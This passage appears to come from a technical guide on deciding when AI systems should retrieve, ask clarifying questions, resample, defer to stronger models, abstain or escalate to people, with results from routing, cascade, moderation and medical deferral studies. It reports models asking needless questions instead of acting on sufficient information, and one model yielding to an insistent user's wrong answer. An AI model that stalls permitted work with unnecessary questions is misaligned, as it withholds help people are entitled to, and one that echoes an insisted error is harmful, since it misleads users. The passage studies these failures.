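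A model may still answer wrongly when given the right passage if the conversation already contains a wrong answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected questions that four open models had answered wrongly without documents. They put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation, either as a confident earlier reply or as a claim that the user insisted on. They then supplied passages containing the right answer.

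Three of the models lost at most about two percentage points of accuracy when their own earlier answer stayed in the conversation. The fourth, Nemotron-3-Nano, fell from 73.2% to 57.2%, and to 40.3% when the user insisted. The insistent user also reduced gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%, but that model declined to answer more often than it repeated its earlier error. For a model that behaves like Nemotron, a system could start a fresh conversation after retrieval and leave out the earlier answer, since accuracy was higher when the same passages came without it.

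The same study then let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves, and intervened at different stages:

- Returning 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of answer-bearing documents found by 8.6 points. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points either way.
- Placing a page with the answer first in the results guaranteed that it was listed, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs.
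- Putting the decisive passage straight into the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with supplying a passage that did not settle the question.

Nemotron still failed to answer in 19 of the 51 runs where it had the decisive passage from the start. It searched until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, then returned nothing when asked for a final answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave an answer in the required format. The experiments on page placement and passage delivery used only about 25 questions per model, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the experiments show that improving only the search engine may leave most of the errors in place.

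### When is a question to the user worth asking?

A missing detail matters only if it changes what the assistant should do. An employee's hours matter for the earlier question about leave. But if the same employee asks which form to use, and everyone uses the same form, the assistant can answer without knowing their hours.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a precise rule. For each possible value of the missing detail, let A be the set of acceptable actions:

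act if A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … contains at least one action

The system should ask the user when there is an acceptable action for each possible answer but no single action is acceptable for all of them. For example, a group choosing an apartment may not have said which of two features it prefers. If the same apartment is best either way, the system can recommend it without asking. If the best apartment depends on the preference, the system should ask. If no apartment meets the group's limits on rent and commuting time, knowing the preference will not help, and the system should propose the smallest permitted change to those limits.

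The researchers tested this rule on 4,320 tasks that involved sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. In half of the tasks the model had enough information to act, and in the other half it needed to ask a question or propose a change. Most errors by the two leading models were failures to act when they had enough information.

| Model | All decision errors | Errors when it should have acted | Errors when it should have asked or proposed a change |
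|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 321 | 303 (14% of these tasks) | 18 (under 1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 551 | 468 (22%) | 83 (4%) |

Part of this caution came from the instructions. Li and colleagues used a separate set of 1,080 tasks, arranged in pairs that looked alike but called for different decisions. GPT-6 Astra made both decisions correctly in 76.7% of pairs. When the instructions spelled out what each kind of response had to contain, its score rose to 98.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved too. A developer should therefore try clearer instructions before adding a router to suppress unnecessary questions. However, the tasks stated all the possible preferences so that a program could work out the correct decision, whereas in ordinary requests the model has to think of the possibilities itself.

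Training data can also discourage needless questions. The labelling rules in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forbid using a question as the cautious default. The correct label is to answer or act if the system already has enough information, and that the system cannot answer if no realistic reply from the user would solve the problem.

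A router that relies on one confidence score has trouble applying such rules, because a vague request and a hard task can both lower the score. ConfuseBench showed how often models mistake one cause of difficulty for another. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates vague requests from hard tasks by changing only the prompt. Before each action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 to 1, then separately rates its confidence in the action. It must ask for clarification if the first rating is 0.5 or more, but low confidence in the action does not trigger a question.

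Matsnev tested five models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. The tests used a different kind of F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of vague requests it asked about. On household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence score and 36% higher than with a method that also kept earlier scores in the conversation.

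These gains are less impressive compared with an agent that always asks. Since half of the requests were vague, that agent would have an F1 of 0.67 and make the correct decision 50% of the time. The new method averaged an F1 of 0.68 on household tasks, with 68% of decisions correct, but only 0.46 on shopping tasks, with 49% correct. On shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about roughly 10% of the vague requests, while GLM-4.7 asked about 83% and was right to ask in 69% of the cases where it asked. Separating the two kinds of doubt worked better than using a single score, but most of the models were still unreliable at deciding when to ask on shopping tasks.

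The extra ratings may also distract the agent from its work. Across all tests, including ordinary tasks with nothing removed, average task success was 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with the new method. A difference that small could be chance. But Matsnev found a larger drop on some harder tasks, and saw agents spend much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete.

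In those tests, the simulated user always supplied the missing details. Real users may ignore the question or not know the answer. In the leave example, asking cost 5 units and left a 5% chance of error once the employee replied. If only half of employees reply and the system gives the rest its first answer, the total cost rises from 10 to 27.5, above the 20 for declining immediately. If the system declines when no reply comes, the total is 17.5. Under that policy, asking is better than declining immediately as long as more than a third of employees reply. Some employees may not know whether their contract counts as part time, so retrieval is better than asking if the system can look up the contract.

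## When does sampling again or calling a stronger model help?

Resampling gives a model more attempts but, unlike retrieval or a clarifying question, no new information. It can correct a slip in arithmetic but can't supply a missing fact. Deferral, which passes the query to a stronger model, can fix both kinds of mistake if that model knows more or reasons better. But each deferred query costs money, even when the stronger model also gets it wrong.

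### Voting and best-of-n

A majority vote returns the most common of several answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample independently has a chance p of being right. A vote of five is right if at least three of the samples are:

chance that the vote is right = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that a vote of five is right | Change in percentage points |
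|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | −14 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 68% | +8 |
| 80% | 94% | +14 |
| 95% | 99.9% | +5 |

Majority voting can correct occasional errors, but it makes an error more likely if the error appears in most samples. If the model gives the wrong answer in 40% of samples, a vote of five is wrong 32% of the time. At 70%, the vote is wrong 84% of the time. Voting can't correct an error that appears in every sample, however many samples are taken.

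A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help. A model that is 60% accurate on every question rises to 68% with a majority vote over five samples. A model that is 90% accurate on half of the questions and 30% accurate on the rest has the same average, but voting changes its accuracy to 99% on the first half and 16% on the second. Its overall accuracy falls from 60% to 58%.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If it appears in 30% of samples and ten different wrong answers appear in 7% each, a vote over enough samples will usually select it. This is why voting suits arithmetic, as in the holiday-pay example.

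Voting also requires answers that the system can match, such as numbers or names. Two good essays or computer programs may have little text in common. For these, a system can use best-of-n selection, in which it generates n answers, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. Only one of the n answers has to be right:

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 30%, five samples include a right answer 83% of the time, so a perfect checker would find one that often. A vote between two possible answers would be right only 16% of the time. A thorough set of tests for a computer program can come close to a perfect checker.

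Most checkers make mistakes, and extra samples don't remove them. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones. If 30 of 100 samples are right, it accepts those 30 and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 68% of the time. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some answer will pass, but an accepted answer is still right 68% of the time. On a harder question, where 5% of samples are right, an accepted answer is right 21% of the time.

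### Which queries deserve more samples?

A fixed policy might draw five samples for every query. A router could draw more for some queries than for others, but giving the most samples to the hardest queries can make the results worse. Suppose a service receives 100 two-answer questions at each of four levels of difficulty, where a single sample is right 30%, 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. Drawing four extra samples for every question would add about 14 right answers in total, because the gains on the three easier groups outweigh the loss on the hardest. Drawing them only for the 80% group would also add about 14, with a quarter of the extra computation, while drawing them only for the hardest group would result in about 14 fewer right answers.

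To allot samples well, the router has to predict whether the model's most common answer is right. Agreement among samples can't show this, because it is equally high whether the model gives the right answer in 70% of samples or the same wrong answer in 70%. A probe or an assessor might distinguish the two cases, though Orgad and colleagues' probes did worst on consistent errors.

A system can save some samples without forecasting mistakes. A vote of five can stop as soon as three samples agree, since the remaining two can't change the result. On two-answer questions, this takes an average of 4.1 samples when each sample is right 60% of the time, and 3.2 when each is right 95% of the time. It is slower than drawing all five at once, because the system has to draw at least some of the samples one after another. Evaluations of a router that allots samples by predicted difficulty should compare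 it with this simple rule as well as with a full vote.

Liu and colleagues tested the same idea in their study of hallucination judges, using votes from three different verdict models. Calling the third model only when the first two disagreed gave the same verdicts as calling all three, at roughly half the cost. The vote beat the best of the three models by about one percentage point on two types of error but did worse than that model on the other three, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

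### How a cascade works

In *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, Zellinger and Thomson (2024) describe a cascade in which any model in the sequence can decline the query on behalf of the whole system. Each model except the last has two thresholds, one for deferral and a lower one for abstention:

1. The first model answers the query, and the system estimates the chance that the answer is right.
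2. If the estimate is at or above the deferral threshold, the system returns the answer.
3. If the estimate is below the abstention threshold, the system declines the query without calling another model.
4. If the estimate falls between the two, the system passes the query to the next model, which has its own thresholds.
5. The last model has only an abstention threshold, so the system either returns its answer or declines.

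With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the policy assistant would return an answer with an estimate of 0.9, pass the question to a stronger model if the estimate were 0.5, and decline to answer if it were 0.1.

Deferring the hardest queries sounds sensible, but large models find many of the same queries hard. Zellinger and Thomson compare deferring selected queries with deferring the same number at random:

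change in error rate = Cov(deferred, larger model wrong) − Cov(deferred, smaller model wrong)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when a model errs more often on the deferred queries than on the rest. Deferring hard queries beats deferring random ones only if difficulty raises the smaller model's error rate more than the larger model's.

Suppose half of the queries are easy and half are hard. The smaller model gets 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong, and the larger model gets 5% and 25% wrong. Sending the hard half to the larger model gives an overall error rate of 17.5%, compared with 22.5% for sending a random half. If the larger model got 45% of the hard queries wrong, both methods would give 27.5%, so predicting which queries are hard would not reduce errors even if the router identified every one.

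It is therefore better to predict the chance that the smaller model is wrong and the larger one is right. In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, Warren and Dras (2025) do this without calling the larger model. They trained a very small model to estimate, from the question alone, how confident the larger model would be. A classifier then combined that estimate with signals from several layers of the smaller model. On multiple-choice questions, using older Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, this reduced the number of deferrals by 42.5% in the best case, compared with standard cascades.

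The system can also reuse the stronger model's help on later queries. In *From Deferral to Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the stronger model write a short general strategy for each query it received. When a similar query arrived, the system added the stored strategy to the weaker model's prompt. This cut calls to the stronger model by up to 48% and raised the whole system's accuracy by up to 6.35%. Three of their four main tests used maths problems that included many variations on the same questions, so a service with less repetition may gain less. The weaker model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got only 13% of the questions right in one of those tests, and a current small model would leave less room for improvement.

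### Does it help to decline early?

A cascade could save the abstention decision for its last model, which is the best placed to answer. But if the last model would decline anyway, the system has paid for it without getting an answer. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, tested whether the smaller model can anticipate these cases. They used 16 pairs of models from the Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 families on six benchmarks, and set the thresholds for each pair to minimise a combined loss:

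loss = share of queries answered wrongly + a × cost + b × share declined

The weights a and b express how much the user minds expense and refusals compared with errors. The researchers averaged the results over a range of weights. They fitted the thresholds on about 300 questions per benchmark and tested them on about 1,000.

| Effect of letting the smaller model decline | Average change |
|---|---|
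| Combined loss | −2.2% |
| Cost | −13.0% |
| Error rate | −5.0% |
| Share of queries declined | +4.1 percentage points |

The 5% reduction in errors is relative. The error rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.0%, while the system declined more queries, so the main benefit is the lower cost. Combined loss improved by 7.3% on a summarisation benchmark but by only about 1.2% on average across the other five. On TriviaQA it rose by 2.0%, perhaps because a larger model can often answer factual questions that a smaller one can't, which would make the smaller model's uncertainty a poor guide to whether the larger model will be wrong.

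Even an imperfect forecast of when a larger model will decline to answer can save money. Zellinger and colleagues give the example of a large model that declines 30% of queries. Suppose a smaller model declines a fifth of those queries first, and four out of five of its refusals are ones the larger model would also have made. The smaller model then declines 7.5% of all queries. If declining early costs a tenth as much as running the larger model, the total cost falls by 6.75%, while the share of queries declined rises only from 30% to 31.5%. The gains were largest when the user was sensitive to cost and didn't mind refusals much. Declining early is less attractive for a service whose users have no other source of help.

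### Limiting the error rate of a cascade

The thresholds in a cascade can also guarantee a limit on selective risk. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for models that judge which of two responses is better, and counts a judgment as right if it matches the preference of most human annotators. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, it uses marked cases to calculate the highest plausible error rate at each confidence threshold. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in small steps for as long as that rate stays within the limit. Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids the stricter allowance that Geifman and El-Yaniv make for testing many of them, so the system can usually answer more cases.

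The limit on each model's error rate also holds for the cascade, because the cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the models' rates on the cases they answer. If each model errs on at most 15% of the cases it answers, so does the cascade. The second model's limit has to hold for the cases that reach it, which are usually harder than average.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the replies of two chatbots. The method was meant to reach 85% agreement with human judgments in at least 90% of trials. They ran 1,000 trials with different random splits of the data.

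| Method | Coverage | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, with the threshold that just met the target on the sample | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking the model's confidence at face value failed almost every time, because the model was overconfident. Fitting the threshold without a safety margin failed in nearly half of the trials. The cascade met its target and covered slightly more cases, with GPT-4 making only 17.5% of the judgments. It still met the target in more than 90% of trials when the sample and the test came from different chatbots.

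With this kind of guarantee, using weaker models reduces coverage without raising the permitted error rate. For a target of 80% agreement, the original cascade covered 77.6% of cases at 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4 for everything. A cascade without GPT-4 met the same target at 12.6% of the cost but covered only 68.3% of cases.

The confidence score came from a form of resampling. The researchers prompted each model up to five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's judgments, and averaged the results. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels cut it to 0.113, so most of the improvement came from adding examples and averaging over prompts rather than from imitating real people. In the Chatbot Arena cascade, moving from one prompt to five raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost.

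People also disagreed more about the cases the cascade declined to judge. On average, 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority in those cases, compared with 90.2% in the cases it judged. A stronger model may not help much when people disagree about the right answer, yet this cascade calls every model before it declines.

### When is a stronger model worth its fee?

Peale and colleagues designed a router to avoid paying for stronger models on such queries. It applies the rule described at the start, but splits the cheap model's expected loss into its irreducible and reducible parts:

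- answering with the cheap model = irreducible loss + reducible loss
- deferring to the stronger model = irreducible loss + fee
- abstaining = a fixed penalty

The table gives three invented queries, with a fee of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.40 for abstaining.

| Irreducible loss | Reducible loss | Answer | Defer | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | **0.08** | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | **0.15** | 0.40 |
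| 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.55 | **0.40** |

A router that ranked queries only by the total loss from answering would defer the third query first, because its loss of 0.47 is the highest. Deferring it would remove only 0.02 of that loss and add 0.10 for the call to the stronger model. The second query has a lower total loss but gains far more from the stronger model.

Separating irreducible uncertainty from uncertainty that a stronger model could remove requires several independent labels for each input. Suppose a weak image classifier gives each of 100 pictures a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog. The pictures might all be so blurred that people split evenly on each one, which would make the uncertainty irreducible, or half might plainly show cats and half dogs, in which case a stronger model could get them all right. With one label per picture, both sets would get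 about 50 cat labels and 50 dog labels. Several labels per picture would distinguish the sets, because people disagree about the same picture only in the blurred one.

The router groups inputs by the cheap model's prediction and confidence, then uses the labels to estimate both kinds of loss for each group. It uses the fee and the penalty only when choosing an action, so a developer can change them without retraining anything. Peale and colleagues prove that the router does nearly as well as the best possible rule based on the cheap model's prediction alone, if its estimates of the label patterns are accurate.

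On artificial data with 100 labels per input, the router clearly beat one that used total uncertainty. On three real datasets, total uncertainty did about as well once the weaker model was calibrated. One dataset had images with at least 47 labels each, and the other two had sentence pairs, with 5 labels per pair in one and 100 in the other. Queries with high irreducible loss also tended to have high reducible loss, so separating the two rarely changed which queries to defer. Most of the router's apparent advantage over an uncalibrated model came from correcting that model's confidence.

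A model trained directly to predict the reducible loss also matched or beat the router on some datasets when the measure of loss stayed the same, but it did worse when the measure changed. The router also benefited from being able to choose among answering, deferring and abstaining. On one of the sentence datasets, this gave a lower loss than any method limited to two of those actions.

The weaker models in these experiments were image and text classifiers, not large language models, and the stronger source was the distribution of human labels. The main theory also assumes a source that predicts this distribution perfectly, whereas a real stronger model makes mistakes. To use the method with a language model, a developer would need several independent judgments for each query, which few services collect. A sensible first step is to calibrate the weaker model and use its total uncertainty.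 The extra labels are worthwhile only if many queries are ambiguous without being hard in other ways.

### Does deferral work for every kind of error?

Liu and colleagues tested cascades of verdict models separately on five types of hallucination. Reversing the usual order, they had the most accurate model judge every answer first, and weaker models judge only the answers on which it was least confident. Any gain therefore had to come from the weaker models correctly judging answers that the most accurate model got wrong. The table gives balanced accuracy, with GPT-6 Sol for comparison.

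| Type of error | Best single verdict model | Best cascade | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Invents facts | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| Contradicts or goes beyond the source documents | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| Breaks the user's instructions | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.9% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% |

Deferring to a stronger model helped with the first three types of mistake, at no more than 3.3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. It barely helped with failures to follow instructions. For answers that contradicted themselves, the best cascade deferred nothing, making it identical to the single model. The researchers chose the deferral rates using the same answers they used for the results, but the gains on the first three types remained when they chose the rates using separate answers.

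Poor confidence scores explain only part of this pattern. Confidence was least informative for broken instructions, where its average AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.64. But the average AUROC was 0.70 both for self-contradictions, where deferral gained nothing, and for contradicted facts, where deferral gained the most. For deferral to help, the second model also has to be right where the first is unsure, and the verdict models' errors on broken instructions and self-contradictions overlapped too much for that.

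Here, knowing the kind of error does improve the choice of intervention, and the system doesn't have to predict it if the developer runs a separate check for each kind. The developer can then use the cheap cascade for the checks on facts and source documents, and send the other two checks straight to GPT-6 Sol.

### Do model routers beat the best single model?

Many routers choose a model before any model has answered, using only the text of the query. This works only if different models are good at different things and the router can tell which model suits which query. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models and 21 datasets. The simplest fixed policy sent every query to the model with the highest average accuracy.

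In the first test, the routers chose among 20 small models with about 7 billion parameters each. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores:

| Policy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random model for each query | 48.8% |
| RouterDC, the weakest router | 61.3% |
| The best single model for every query | 68.0% |
| Avengers, the strongest router | 71.9% |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1% |
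| A model that gets the query right, if there is one, chosen with hindsight | 91.6% |

The strongest router scored about four points higher than the best single model, but lower than choosing one model per dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that much of what routers learn may be broad distinctions, such as the difference between maths and programming. A service that already knows the subject of each query could get much of this benefit from a short list matching subjects to models.

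The gap to 91.6% suggests that routers could still improve a great deal. On queries that at most three of the 20 models got right, two of the best routers picked a correct model less than a quarter of the time. But some of the gap comes from lucky guesses that no router could predict. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time.

The second test used 13 leading models with different prices, and GPT-5 was the most accurate of them. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy for up to 31.7% less money. Others did worse than GPT-5 alone. The cascade from *FrugalGPT*, which cut costs by 80% in its original test, was among the methods that struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. However, it chose from its own larger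 set of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of its routing.

Complex routers have not done much better than simple ones. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 11 trained routers with a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past queries and favours the models that did well on them. The nearest-neighbour method's score for ranking the models on each query was within 0.004 of the best trained router's on three benchmarks and slightly higher than all of the trained routers' on a fourth. The trained routers also had no clear advantage on hard queries, where choosing the right model matters most. *LLM Router* (2026) reports that several more complex designs based on the query's text, including two-stage routing, brought no improvement distinguishable from noise.

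A developer can start with the best single model, then try choosing a model by the query's subject or by results on similar past queries. A trained router is worth maintaining only if it beats these simpler methods on the service's own traffic, after counting the cost of running it.

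## When does passing the case to a person help?

Passing a case to a person, like passing it to a stronger model, improves the result only when the person is right and the first model is wrong. But a person is slower than a model, costs more and can handle only a limited number of cases a day, so escalating the wrong cases wastes more than calling another model needlessly.

### Where is the person likelier to be right?

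The simplest trigger escalates every case on which the model's confidence is low. Learning to defer, the approach that Madras and colleagues illustrated with melanomas, compares the model with the person who would take over. It is the expected-cost rule with the person's own errors included:

escalate if harm from a wrong answer × (chance that the person is right − chance that the model is right) > cost of the review

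The two triggers differ most when the hardest cases for the model are also the hardest for people. Suppose the policy assistant receives 1,000 questions. Most are routine. Some concern old contracts from a firm the company took over, and the personnel advisers know these contracts well but the assistant doesn't. Others depend on rules so badly drafted that the advisers often get them wrong too.

| Questions | Number | Assistant right | Adviser right | Extra right answers if all go to an adviser |
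|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 98% | 96% | −12 |
| Old contracts | 200 | 75% | 95% | 40 |
| Badly drafted rules | 200 | 55% | 58% | 6 |

A trigger based on the assistant's doubt would escalate questions about badly drafted rules first, and 200 reviews of those would gain 6 right answers. Reviewing 200 old-contract questions instead would gain 40. Escalating all 1,000 questions would gain only 34, because the advisers make slightly more mistakes than the assistant on routine ones. If a wrong answer does 100 units of harm and a review costs 10, reviewing an old-contract question prevents 20 units of harm on average, which is more than the review costs, while reviewing a question about a badly drafted rule prevents only 3.

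To apply the rule, a developer needs to know how often people are right on each kind of case, which means collecting their answers to questions with known solutions. Many systems skip this step. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), which places a person after a fast model and a slower reasoning model, acknowledges that it treats the person as an "omniscient oracle". If people are never wrong, the rule reduces to escalating the cases the model is most likely to get wrong.

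*Fail Fast, or Ask* also argues that learning to defer is impractical for a huge model that developers can use only through a commercial service, because it requires adapting the model to the person. This objection applies to methods that train the model and the deferral rule together, but a separate router can compare the model with the person without changing the model.

The model's uncertainty is still useful within such a rule. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an uncertainty estimate to a learning-to-defer system that detected fluid around the lungs. The share of patients deferred fell from 69% to 36%, and the F1 score stayed at 0.96.

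### Does selective escalation save money in content moderation?

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested escalation in content moderation, where a platform has to decide whether a post falls into a forbidden or sensitive category. A language model labelled each item with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive, and 3 if the policy's definitions didn't settle the case. A simple linear classifier then estimated the chance that the label was right, from three sources:

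- how the model spread its probability over the possible digits
- the confidence it stated
- whether it had chosen 2 or 3

If the estimate fell below a threshold, the item went to a human reviewer. The researchers also tried having the model reason step by step, but left this out of their results because it raised the model's confidence and made its calibration worse.

The researchers used 1,680 English texts marked for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering violence and military conflict, drugs and alcohol, and content for children. They tested nine models on the videos and seven of those on the texts, all from older GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. The test sets had about 900 text labels, 150 of them wrong, and about 300 video labels, 45 of them wrong.

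The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 on the texts, where the classifier beat the best single measure of token probability for every model. On the videos, its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.89, and it beat the best single measure for only three of the nine models.

Bachar and colleagues turned these forecasts into costs by pricing a review from the reviewer's time and wage, and a missed error from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as a missed error. The table gives their published costs for some of the models.

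| Model and data | Never escalate | Best single measure | Classifier | Items the classifier escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, texts | $127 | $132 | $38 | 148 (16%) |
| GPT-4o, texts | $127 | $74 | $51 | 151 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, texts | $127 | $122 | $77 | 227 (25%) |
| GPT-4o mini, videos | $42 | $37 | $22 | 80 (27%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, videos | $42 | $51 | $40 | 20 (7%) |
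| Llama 3.2 11B, videos | $42 | $38 | $39 | 78 (26%) |

These figures overstate the savings because the cost formula credits each caught error twice. The formula adds a cost for every missed error, so catching an error already avoids that cost, but the formula then subtracts it again. If each caught error counts once, GPT-4o mini's total on the texts is about $123, barely below the $127 for never escalating. For the other six models, the corrected total is no lower than $127, and on the videos no model clearly saves money. The classifier still does much better than the best single measure, which would cost over $200 for GPT-4o mini on the texts.

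The saving is small because reviews are expensive in this example. A review costs 64% as much as a missed error, so it saves money only if the label has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. About 100 of the 148 labels (68%) that the classifier escalated for GPT-4o mini were wrong. If a review cost 30% as much as a missed error, the same escalations would reduce the total cost to about $80. The double credit also made the fitted thresholds escalate too many labels, so refitting them with a corrected formula might save more. The study's test of other prices doesn't help here, since it reports a higher cost for GPT-4o mini when reviews are cheaper.

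These totals assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers were right on 90% of items, GPT-4o mini's corrected total would be about $135, which is more than the total for never escalating.

Bachar and colleagues also suggest using the digits 2 and 3 to route cases. Items with inconclusive evidence would go to senior reviewers, and gaps in the policy would prompt a change to the guidelines or more training for the model. Both digits helped the classifier predict errors, most visibly with two of the Gemini models. But the study didn't test whether handling the two kinds of case differently improves decisions.

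### What does deferral add in medical imaging?

Medical imaging offers fuller evidence on learning to defer, because hospitals have archives in which clinicians' opinions sit beside the eventual diagnosis. The models score images and write no text, but the choice between model and person is the same. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe CoDoC, a deferral system whose results later appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works outside the diagnostic model and uses only that model's confidence score:

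1. Collect past cases with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.
2. Estimate how often the model and the clinician are right at each score, smoothing the estimates so that a few odd cases don't distort them.
3. Weight missed disease against false alarms according to the hospital's priorities.
4. Defer at the scores where the clinician comes out ahead.

When CoDoC defers, clinicians read the scan in their usual way, without the model's opinion.

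The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each scan there, and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares the policies, including two settings of CoDoC that defer to this full process.

| Policy | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
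| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The setting that reduced false alarms cut readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The system was more accurate than either the readers or the model alone because the two made different mistakes.

Deferral can also add nothing. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data on 23,954 people screened in Dhaka. All five did better than the radiologists on average. Deferral still improved three of them, raising the share of people correctly cleared by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, so a model that is better overall can gain from a person's help on some cases. It did not improve the two strongest systems. To find out whether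 a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test answers, but it still hardly improved on the two models alone. A developer can run the same check on archived cases before hiring reviewers.

Sometimes we can tell which cases a person handles better and which the model handles better. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. A system that chose between them needed 73.7–92.0% fewer radiologist assessments.

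CoDoC's results come from old records. The readers had seen every scan, easy and hard, and didn't know that a model would later choose some of their opinions. In use, they would see fewer and harder cases, and might read them differently. A prospective study, which follows new patients, is therefore more informative about the workflow. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports on one in which radiologists read about a third of the scans and the system excluded the rest as low-risk. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and the number of women called back for more tests rose by almost 15%, so each call-back was about as likely as before to find a cancer. The system chose which scans the radiologists read by risk of disease, and didn't estimate whether they would do better than the model.

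### What happens when a language model warns clinicians?

Most research with language models has tested the reverse arrangement, in which the clinician decides first and the model flags possible mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and raises a red alert if the recorded diagnosis or treatment looks wrong or harmful. OpenAI reports that in a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

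In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool's effect on patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who often work without a senior colleague to consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose officer didn't. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

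Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But officers with the tool did keep better records, with about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and the same increase in the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan.

The effect may be small partly because clinicians often disregard accurate warnings, even when they receive them in time. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision about the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

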